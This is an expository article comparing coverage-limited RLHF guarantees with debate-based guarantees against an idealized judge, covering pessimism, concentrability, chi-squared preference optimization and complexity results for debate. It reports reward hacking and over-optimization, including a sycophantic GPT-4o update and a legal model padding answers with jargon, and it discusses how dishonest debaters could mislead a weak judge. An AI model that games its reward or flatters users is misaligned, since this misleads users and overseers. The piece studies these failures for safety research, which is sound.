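# Guarantees that a model matches an ideal judge, compared with guarantees limited by preference data

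## What a guarantee about a trained model is measured against

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them partly on human judgments of their answers. Researchers would like to prove that a model trained in a certain way does nearly as well as some standard over some range of tasks. The literature uses two main standards. Some theorems compare the model with the best behaviour that its training data gives evidence about. Others compare the model's output with the conclusion of an idealized judge, a person with unlimited patience for checking. The choice of standard matters most where people want a model to do better work than any human has done, because there are no examples of such work to put in the data and nobody can grade it at a glance.

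### Learning from preferences

A language model takes a text prompt and produces a text response. It gives every possible response a probability and draws one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Theorists therefore treat the model as a policy π, a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses, and training changes these distributions.

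Preference data are records of which of two or more responses a person preferred. In the standard setup, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, lay out formally, an existing model (the reference policy) writes two responses to one prompt and a person marks the better one. The theory assumes a hidden score behind these choices, the true reward r*(x, a) of response a to prompt x. A person then prefers a to b with probability

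exp r*(x, a) / (exp r*(x, a) + exp r*(x, b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its chance is about 73 percent. Nobody observes r* directly, so developers fit a second network, the reward model, whose scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The reward model can then score responses that no person has seen.

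Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally have the language model generate many responses and adjust it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The last step usually includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution has moved from the reference policy's. RLHF was central to the success of ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

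### Over-optimization

A reward model is most reliable near the responses that people actually compared. Reinforcement learning favors high-scoring responses, including some that score high only because the reward model is wrong about them. This leads to over-optimization, or reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. Huang and colleagues describe it as the policy drifting outside the region that the human labels cover. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model does get better at earning the score, but the score doesn't quite match what people wanted. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Preference data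 that overweights supportive answers can encourage such flattery.

During training, a model's quality usually rises and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) credits the measurement of this curve to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who in 2023 used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human raters. They found that the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Newer training methods produce similar curves. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using an AI judge that scored answers against a checklist, and had a stronger AI judge grade the same model at intervals. The first judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and had fallen below that peak by step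 600. This case is related to RLHF but is not an instance of it, because the reward came from an AI judge with a checklist.

A faulty reward model does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the reward model's score always equals the true reward plus the same constant. The ranking is still correct even though every score is wrong, so picking the top-scoring response does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimization selects.

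In law, a model's reward can rise while its accuracy falls. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50 percent to 7 percent as its reward rose. Most of that fall came from missing answers, because the model often filled its length limit with prose that would have looked like legal work to a careless reader and never reached the line for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk built this reward by hand, and a longer limit might have changed the result a good deal.

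### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee against failures like these has four parts: a reference point to compare the model with, a set of inputs on which the comparison holds, an error (how far the model may fall short) and a probability that the whole statement is true. Guarantees about preference learning typically take the form that Huang and colleagues use,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε,

where π̂ is the trained policy, π* is the policy chosen for comparison, and J is the average true reward over prompts drawn from some distribution. The reference point is π*. The inputs are prompts from that distribution, and since J is an average, a policy can satisfy the inequality and still fail badly on a rare prompt. The error is ε. The probability enters because the preference data are a random sample, and an unlucky sample can mislead any method.

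All four parts need to be read together. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a bound of ε = 3 is vacuous because every possible policy satisfies it. A tiny ε is also of little use if π* is a poor policy.

### A contract that nobody has time to read

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a long legal contract as its motivating example. Every passage must be correct, since a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions, and only human judgment can determine what counts as correct. But an expert who reads the whole contract produces only one training label.

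Suppose a firm trains a drafting model on lawyers' comparisons of earlier drafts. With a coverage guarantee, the firm would know that the model drafts nearly as well as any policy the data covers. Roughly, the data covers a policy if the comparisons include enough of the kind of draft that the policy would write. The coverage coefficient, defined in the next section, measures this. The firm would not learn from the guarantee how close its model comes to a policy that drafts far better than anything in the data.

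A second limit is that the true reward r* in the theorem is whatever score explains the lawyers' choices. If the lawyers skimmed and preferred a better-looking draft in which clause 380 contradicts clause 12, then r* also ranks that draft higher. More comparisons by skimming lawyers would make the estimate of r* more accurate, but r* would still favor the draft with the contradiction.

More preference data also improves a policy only slowly. Aouad and colleagues study a simplified model in which each response has an independent reward drawn from a bell curve and the dataset holds M comparisons. The gain over the starting policy can grow no faster than √(log M), because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40 percent.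 In their experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human raters, √(log M) closely fitted the best achievable gains, though log M fitted about as well in some settings.

A guarantee relative to a judge measures a model against what the judge would accept after checking everything. When a lawyer judges contracts, for example, the guarantee doesn't require any earlier contract to have been good. A draft better than any lawyer has written can pass every check, as long as the lawyer judging it can carry out each check individually.

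Two proposals from 2018 started this line of work, both based on the observation that people cannot directly judge work beyond their ability. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks into three levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks. They cannot perform those at the second level, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can recognize a good result. They can do neither for the hardest tasks, because the flaw in an answer may be too subtle to spot. The paper suggests having two AI systems argue over the answer and a person decide who won. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is aimed at tasks like setting economic policy or designing a transit system. Its method, iterated amplification, lets a person answer a hard question with the help of several copies of the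 model, then trains the model to reproduce the joint answer.

### The idealized judge

An ideal judge's conclusions must be defined before anyone can prove a theorem about them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) informally defines them as the answers a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, access to all the world's knowledge, and as long as they liked to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. This target is attractive but vague, and the essay concedes that it may not be well defined for actual people.

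The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives a narrower, formal definition of the judge, which has two parts. The judgment oracle O stands for human judgment. It is a black box that takes a single question u and returns yes or no, without a reason. The procedure M is a set of instructions that can put questions to O at any step. The target is M^O(x), the output of running M on an input x with access to O. For a language model, M corresponds to instructions in ordinary language, and O can also include other outside feedback such as search results.

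For the contract, x is the draft, and M might consist of asking whether each passage says what the client wants, asking whether each pair of passages conflicts, and accepting the draft if every answer is favourable. A draft with 2,000 passages has 1,999,000 pairs, which makes 2,001,000 questions in all. At a minute each, they would take one lawyer about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 working years. Nobody will ever run this M, but its output is still a definite yes or no, so a theorem can refer to it.

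This judge is ideal only in how much it checks. O answers each question as the lawyer would, mistakes included, so if the lawyer always misreads indemnity clauses, that misreading carries over to M^O(x). The result also depends on M. The instructions above, for example, would miss three clauses that conflict only when taken together. In a more realistic variant, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let O answer with some randomness, as people do.

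The practical question is whether a real judge who asks only a few questions can reach M^O(x) with help from a stronger party that may be dishonest. Researchers call the stronger party a prover, or a debater when there are two, and often call the judge a verifier.

### What a protocol has to achieve

Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim can get the judge to accept it. If M^O would pass the contract, an honest drafting model can get the judge to pass it, no matter what objections an opposing model raises.

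Soundness means that the judge rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. If two clauses conflict, the drafting model can persuade the judge to accept the contract no more than, say, one time in a hundred. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) writes this error probability as δ, and in the strictest version the bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a judge who rejects everything is perfectly sound and one who accepts everything is perfectly complete. A modestly reliable judge can become more reliable by repeating the procedure and taking the majority verdict. If each run is independently right two times in three, the majority of fifteen runs is right about 91 percent of the time.

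A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, and an average-case guarantee holds for most inputs drawn from some distribution. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) aim for an average-case guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, with correct answers to almost all questions from a given source. For the firm, that could mean sound verdicts on 99 of every 100 contracts in its usual business, but the remaining contract may be the merger the firm depends on, which a worst-case guarantee would cover.

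The last term, equilibrium, comes from game theory and means a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For example, if a critic model exposes every false statement in a draft, and the drafter loses whenever that happens, an honest drafter gains nothing by starting to lie while the critic's strategy stays the same. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium of a debate, both sides would tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

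In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, honest play is best no matter what the opponent does, so the critic can use one checking routine against every drafter. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it, so the critic may need a routine fitted to the drafter it faces. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that training toward a dominant strategy is much more stable in practice.

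## Pessimistic learning from preference data and the coverage it needs

Pessimism is the usual way to get a coverage guarantee, and it is easiest to see in a problem much smaller than language. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) explain it with a choice among a few options, each with a record of past results.

Suppose a firm is choosing between two contract templates, and clients have scored past drafts from 0 to 1. Template A averaged 0.70 over 5,000 drafts, and template B averaged 0.90 over only two. If the firm picks the higher average, it picks B on almost no evidence. A pessimistic firm instead works out a range that very probably contains each template's true average, then picks the template whose range has the highest lower end. A standard 95 percent range is about 0.68 to 0.72 for A and 0 to 1 for B, so the firm picks A. B might be better,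 but the firm gives up that chance to avoid doing much worse than a template it knows well.

The same reasoning works for policies. Suppose L(π) is a number computed from the data that, with high probability, lies below the true value J(π) for every policy at once. Typically L(π) is the lowest value that π has under any reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one does. Pessimism outputs the policy π̂ with the largest L. For any comparison policy π*,

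J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximizes L, and the last is at most zero because L is a lower bound on J. So the shortfall is at most J(π*) − L(π*), the gap between J and its lower bound at π*. This holds however little can be learned from the data about other policies.

A greedy method, which maximizes the plain estimate, lacks this protection. Its shortfall also includes the estimation error on π̂, and it may have chosen π̂ because that error was large. Ruling this out in general requires good data on every policy the method might choose.

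### The coverage coefficient

The remaining step is to bound J(π*) − L(π*), which depends on how well accuracy on the data carries over to the responses that π* would write. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so let e(a, b) be the error that a candidate reward function r makes about the difference between responses a and b. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is then

C(π) = max over r of (average of e when π writes a and the data policy writes b)² / (average of e² when the data policy writes both),

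where r ranges over the reward class, the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible. This is a one-step version, adapted to comparisons, of a definition in Jiang and Xie's survey. If C(π) = 10 and a reward function has a mean squared error of 0.001 on the data, its average error on π's responses is at most √(10 × 0.001) = 0.1.

Theorists call C a concentrability coefficient. A guarantee with single-policy concentrability depends only on C(π*), so only the comparison policy needs good coverage. A guarantee with all-policy concentrability depends on the largest C among all the policies that the method could output, which can be enormous. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which each path is a separate policy. Whatever the data, some path in the tree has a coefficient at least as large as the number of paths. Responses made of tokens (words or pieces of words) form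 such a tree, and ten-token responses over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens give about 10⁴⁷ paths.

Huang and colleagues use a simpler coefficient that ignores the reward class. It is the average of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over responses sampled from π, where π_ref is the reference policy that generated the data. It equals 1 when π is π_ref and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at least as large as the error ratio above, so it is a safe substitute, though sometimes a very loose one.

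### What the bound comes to in numbers

With n comparisons, a set Π of candidate policies and a failure probability δ, the guarantee has the form

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

With n = 100,000 comparisons and a log term of 10, and ignoring the constant, the bound on the shortfall is about 0.03 for a comparison policy with C = 10. That is a useful guarantee if rewards run from 0 to 1. With C = 1,000,000 the bound is 10, which is vacuous, and reducing it to 0.03 would take ten billion comparisons. For the reference policy, where C = 1, the bound is 0.01, so pessimistic training should at least not make the model much worse than the one that generated the data.

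The constant in Huang and colleagues' theorem includes a large factor, V·exp(2R), where R is the largest possible true reward and V limits the reward differences that the trained policy can imply. Even at V's lowest value, 2R, the factor is about 15 for R = 1, which turns 0.03 into 0.47, and about 220,000 for R = 5. The exponential comes from the Bradley–Terry model, under which people's choices barely distinguish one large reward gap from another. They prefer the better response 99.3 percent of the time when the gap is five points and 99.8 percent of the time when it is six.

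A log term of 10 is optimistic too. At δ = 0.05 it allows for about 1,100 candidate policies, whereas counting every setting of a billion 16-bit weights would give a log term of about 11 billion. Finer methods lower this figure by counting nearly identical policies as one, but it's unclear by how much for a real language model. The bound also depends on √C only if the training method's penalty suits the comparison policy's coefficient, which nobody knows in advance. Without that knowledge, C replaces √C, and the first example gives 0.1 instead of 0.03.

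### An example where more data doesn't help

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a problem in which the standard method of fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and picking the top-scoring response fails however many comparisons it has. In a contract version of their problem, each draft may contain a harsh penalty clause, which lowers its true reward by 1, and a plain-language summary, which raises it by 0.1.

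| Draft | Penalty clause | Summary | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 | n − 1, all against draft 2 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 | n − 1 against draft 1, one against draft 3 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 | one, against draft 2 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 | none |

Only one comparison, draft 2 against draft 3, bears on the penalty clause. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the lawyer has about a 27 percent chance of preferring draft 2 in that comparison. When that happens, the fitted reward scores the clause as an improvement, and the standard method picks draft 1 or 2, which is at least one point worse than draft 4. The average loss is therefore at least 0.1 for every n, because more comparisons of drafts 1 and 2 give information only about the summary.

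Pessimism avoids the trap. A single comparison leaves the value of the clause very uncertain, so the worst-case values of drafts 1 and 2 are low. Draft 4 differs from draft 3 only by the summary, whose value is known precisely from the other n − 1 comparisons. Given enough data, the pessimistic method picks draft 4 even though no lawyer has seen it, and the method's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n.

No method can improve much on pessimism across all problems with a given level of coverage. When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, Zhu and colleagues prove that for any method there is a problem with coefficient at most C on which it falls short by at least a constant times √(C·d/n). This matches their upper bound for pessimism up to constants, with d in place of log |Π|. Their proof uses prompts where the best response is one of two candidates, and only a small share of the comparisons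 (2/C) involve the first. If the gap between the candidates is small enough, the comparisons look almost the same whichever one is better, so any method must often choose the wrong one.

### Why the usual penalty is too weak

Developers rarely compute lower bounds and rely on the KL penalty instead. Zhu and colleagues saw their analysis as a rationale for the penalty, since staying near the reference policy keeps the model inside the data's coverage. Huang and colleagues later showed that the KL penalty is too weak to keep it there.

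Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is a factor of 485 million. A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between π/π_ref and 1, limits the factor to about 1 + R/β, or 21 for the same values.

The chi-squared penalty suits the problem because it equals the density version of the coverage coefficient, up to a constant shift and scale. Training with it maximizes the estimated reward minus β·C(π), which makes the proof of the guarantee short. Let ε be the typical reward error on the data, so that ε² is roughly log(|Π|/δ)/n. The reward model can overestimate the trained policy's reward by at most about ε√C(π̂), but the penalty subtracts β·C(π̂). The difference ε√C − βC is never more than ε²/(4β), however large C gets, which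 limits what a policy can gain by moving to responses where the reward model has no data. For the comparison policy, the reward error and penalty together add at most about ε√C(π*) + β·C(π*). Choosing β = ε/√C(π*) makes every term about ε√C(π*), which gives the bound.

Huang and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO computes rewards from the policy, as β log z with z = π/π_ref, instead of using a separate reward model. It then adjusts the policy until these rewards fit the recorded choices. χPO replaces log z with z + log z. The added z supplies the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps every response's probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

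They illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy produces a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each appear with probability 1/(2n). The fourth response is worth 0 and appears almost half the time. In about 14 percent of datasets, neither rare response appears, so the comparisons contain no evidence about which is better, and the fitted reward may favor the wrong one. If it does, with n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the DPO formula puts about 69 percent of the probability on the worthless rare response. With the same mistaken reward and the same β, χPO puts about 0.05 percent there and nearly all the rest on the safe response. A larger β reduces DPO's error but also keeps it close to the reference policy, which produces worthless responses almost half the time. Huang and colleagues prove, with a more elaborate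 construction, that no value of β fixes this problem.

Coverage remains central in work from 2026. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a chi-squared coefficient to bound how much worse a reward model gets as the policy moves away from the model's training data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) requires coverage only of policies within a certain KL distance of the reference, but notes that a KL limit alone does not bound the density ratio. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence.

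χPO's guarantee depends entirely on the hidden score that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. That score may not exist if preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Huang and colleagues prove that a guarantee based on single-policy concentrability is then impossible in general.

### How large the coefficient gets for language models

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) conclude that good coverage is probably unrealistic for language models. They cite a training run from Bai and colleagues (2022) in which the average density ratio between the trained model and its starting point rose above exp(25), or about 72 billion. With n = 100,000 and a log term of 10, a coefficient that size gives a bound of about 2,700 for a reward between 0 and 1.

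Ratios this large arise easily because responses are long and the ratio multiplies across tokens. If training makes each token only 10 percent more likely, the ratio for the whole response passes exp(25) after about 260 tokens. The ratio can be much larger when the data comes from a different model. Ye and colleagues used Google's Gemma-7B-it as the data source for training the smaller Gemma-2B-it, and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two. The density coefficient is at least the exponential of the KL divergence from the data policy, so a target policy with a divergence of 456.4 would have a coefficient of around 10¹⁹⁸ or more.

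The exp(25) figure is dated and describes a single run. Some newer recipes update the reference policy during training, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes how resetting it can preserve another kind of coverage, the probability that the model gives to good responses. But resetting the reference does not add human comparisons, and the reward model still depends on the existing ones.

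### Coverage of responses nobody wrote

Density ratios can make the data look less informative than it is. In the penalty-clause example, the density ratio is infinite because draft 4 appears in no comparison, yet we can learn nearly everything about that draft from the data. Jiang and Xie show that this holds generally when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The data then needs to be informative only about the target policy's average features, and need not contain the policy's responses or even whole texts similar to them. A contract with a new combination of clauses is well covered if earlier comparisons show what each clause is worth.

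The evidence that Ye and colleagues cite does not settle the matter. Their theorem uses an error ratio, which can be modest even when the density ratio is exp(25) if the reward model generalizes well. A reward model built on a pretrained language model does start with features that apply to new text.

This requires assuming that the reward class contains the true reward. In the contract example, the assumption is that the summary adds 0.1 to the reward of any draft. Suppose instead that the summary helps only by explaining the penalty clause, and is misleading in a draft without that clause. Draft 4 is then worse than draft 3, but every reward function in the class gives draft 4 the higher reward, because the class can't represent the interaction between the summary and the clause. Pessimism doesn't protect against this error, because it takes the worst case only over reward functions in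 the class, and the true one isn't among them.

A richer class can express more interactions, but it also contains more reward functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere, which raises C again. The theory is also weaker for richer classes. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to nonlinear rewards, but they get an error term that depends on the reward function's curvature and does not vanish as n grows. They leave open how to remove it. Ye and colleagues note that the uncertainty has no closed form for general neural networks, so practitioners use heuristics instead. A developer may therefore have good coverage through shared features but be unable to prove it.

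### Work better than the data

If the reference policy produces drafts of a certain quality with probability p, a policy that always produces such drafts has a density coefficient of at least 1/p. For drafts as good as the best tenth of the data, the coefficient can be as low as 10, which is low enough for the guarantee to be useful. Preference training can therefore make a model reliably good where its starting point was only occasionally good. If humans wrote the data, this is an improvement over average human work.

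Drafts that occur once in a million have a density coefficient of at least a million. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 drafts and has only about an 18 percent chance of including even one of them. For drafts better than any the reference policy could write, p is zero and the density coefficient is infinite. Only shared features can then lower the error ratio, and they are least reliable for exceptional work, which may be good for reasons that never came up in the comparisons.

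Such a policy may still be good. The bound is an upper limit on the shortfall, which could be zero even when the limit is 10 or 2,700. The matching lower bound applies to the hardest problem with a given coefficient, and contract drafting may be much easier. Training from fixed comparisons often works in practice. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, and its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 4.6 to 9.4 percent. A version that collected new comparisons during training reached 17.7 percent. This is consistent with coverage having limited the first version, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

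Even good coverage may not be enough. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies tasks of H steps in which people compare only finished attempts. If the value of an attempt is the sum of its steps' values, pessimism still works, with a shortfall of order H²√(C/n), where C now measures coverage one step at a time. But if an attempt counts only when every step succeeds, even a learner who sees whether each attempt succeeded may need a number of attempts that grows like 2^H, with C no larger than 2.

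For example, a contract might have 30 clauses with two possible wordings each, and have a value of 1 only if all 30 wordings are right. Drafts that choose wordings at random contain each right wording half the time, so the step-by-step coverage is excellent. But only about one draft in a billion is fully correct, and a failed draft shows only that something in it was wrong. By Ren and Xie's bound, getting the average shortfall below one eighth requires more than 250 million labelled drafts. If lawyers instead reliably marked each clause right or wrong, a single draft would be enough.

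## Debate with unlimited debaters and with efficient ones

In a debate, two opposed AI systems look for the one point on which a human's judgment would decide the matter, so a lawyer judging a debate about a long contract doesn't have to mark every clause. In 2018, Irving and colleagues showed that a weak judge can settle extremely hard questions this way if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about easier questions in which honest debaters need only a realistic amount of computation.

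### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, but the debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full list of considerations. A debater who abandons it loses, so Alice can't switch to Hawaii once Bob has argued successfully for Bali over Alaska.

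The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test when the judge is human, but they proved a version of it with an algorithm as the judge.

### What a weak judge can settle

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. The class PSPACE limits memory in the same way but puts no limit on time. This allows very long computations, since a computer with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, before it repeats one. PSPACE includes deciding who wins from a position in Go with a turn limit, counting the primes below a huge number, and running a deterministic simulation for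 exponentially many steps.

The judge in the theorem is a polynomial-time algorithm H. What H can settle depends on how many moves it watches:

| Moves before the verdict | What has to be true for a "yes" | Problems settled | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question q | P | Supervised learning |
| One | There is an x such that H accepts q and x | NP | Reinforcement learning |
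| Two | There is an x such that, for every y, H accepts q, x and y | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | The same, with "there is" and "for every" alternating throughout | PSPACE | Longer games |

The theorem covers the last row. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many moves gives the right answer. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits this result to Chandra and Stockmeyer, who published it in 1976. Much later, Irving and colleagues contributed the idea of treating it as a model for training AI.

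### One small formula, move by move

The proof uses quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements about true-or-false variables that begin with a string of "there is" and "for every". For example:

There is an x such that for every y there is a z with (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

The last two brackets both hold exactly when y and z differ. Alice claims the formula is true and chooses the "there is" variables, while Bob denies it and chooses the "for every" variable. The judge only has to put in the three values and check the brackets.

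1. Alice sets x to true, which satisfies the first bracket whatever Bob does.
2. Bob sets y to false.
3. Alice sets z to true, the opposite of y.

All three brackets are true, so Alice wins. If Bob had set y to true, she would have set z to false and still won. If she had started by setting x to false, Bob would have won by setting y to false.

If Alice must instead choose both x and z before Bob chooses y, Bob can copy her value of z. One of the last two brackets then fails, so Alice loses whatever she chooses, and the reordered formula is false. In general, Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true, because that is what "there is" and "for every" mean. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but the debate takes 100 moves and the judge evaluates only one assignment.

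The remaining step is to turn any PSPACE problem into such a game. A computation with s bits of memory has at most 2^s states, so it finishes within 2^s steps or never. Suppose Alice claims that it ends in "yes". She writes down the state of the memory at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half that he thinks is wrong. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and so on. After s rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half is false in every round, and Bob can keep choosing a false one until she has to defend a step that the computation would never take. If her claim is true, she can give the real midpoints, and the final step will be correct whichever halves Bob picks.

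Debates of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE either, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins by trying the lines of play one at a time and reusing the same memory for each.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem describes what happens when both debaters play optimally, but it does not show that training would produce such play. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake in applying H, and people do make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may not be able to change the judge's mind.

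A judge's mistakes can also cause a larger number of mistakes by the debaters. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. For any number d above 1, they construct a problem in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. The learner's error rate may therefore stay far above the judge's, whereas in ordinary online learning from labels it eventually falls to roughly the share of wrong labels.

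The third assumption is unlimited computing power, which the efficient version of debate removes for the honest side.

### How little the judge has to read

Even a polynomial-time judge may have to read a long transcript, and human judges have limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the required reading by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the question and the transcript that the judge must look at to be certain of the right verdict.

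A judge working alone has to read every bit of a million-bit string to decide whether it contains an odd number of ones, because changing any bit changes the answer. In a debate, Alice writes down after each bit whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. If her final answer is false, one of her entries doesn't follow from the entry before it, and Bob names its position. The judge then reads 23 bits: 20 for the position, two for the entries, and one for the input bit between them.

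The judge must read at least 20 bits. After each bit, there are two possible positions it could read next, depending on the bit's value, so a judge that reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could ever read. Those positions must include all million input bits, since any of them can change the answer.

The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. After any debate, Alice can write out the whole calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, as a circuit of simple logic gates with a value for each gate. Bob points to a gate whose value is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. For a circuit of m gates, this takes at most log₂ m + 3 bits. A polynomial-time judge has a circuit of polynomial size, so a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of "around 20" bits for a million-bit input, however hard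 the problem, but that is the minimum, and their general bound is higher when the judge's rule is complicated. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the bound is still only 43 bits.

The bound also connects debate to a famously hard task in computer science, proving that particular problems need large circuits. A proof that the judge needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits for some problem in NP would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n. So it may be very hard to find a problem where the judge provably needs much more than the minimum.

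Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) had already reduced the judge's reading even further in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*. They showed that a judge who picks places at random can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. Their debaters write in an error-correcting code, so a single lie corrupts many bits and a random check is likely to hit one. This doesn't contradict the 20-bit minimum, because their count leaves out the judge's reading of the question itself and their judge accepts a small chance of error. The method relies on rewriting the judge's calculation as algebra, which nobody can do when part of the calculation is a black box such as human judgment.

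In the 2026 result, the judge is a circuit and the debaters are still unlimited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge must consult a person about values or when the debaters have limited time.

### When an honest debater can't keep up

Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge asks her to split the range, and she says that four lie below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the claim about the upper half. She splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second claim. Two more rounds bring her to the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check.

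Bob wins because he knows the true count in every range. For primes below 2²⁰⁰, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or some 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second. Without those counts, Bob may know that Alice's total is suspicious without knowing which half to attack. The theorem's guarantee that honesty wins therefore doesn't apply to any debater that could exist, even though the judge's work remains easy.

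Lechner and colleagues doubt that AI will ever have the powers that the 2018 theorem assumes. Under a common hypothesis in computer science, a standard theoretical computer can efficiently simulate any physical one. If so, a superhuman AI is still an ordinary computer and is unlikely to solve the worst cases of PSPACE problems. They expect its advantage over people to come more from what it has learned about the world.

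In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore required instead that the honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The judge must be far faster than the debaters and ask a human only a few questions. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

### Checking one step out of two million

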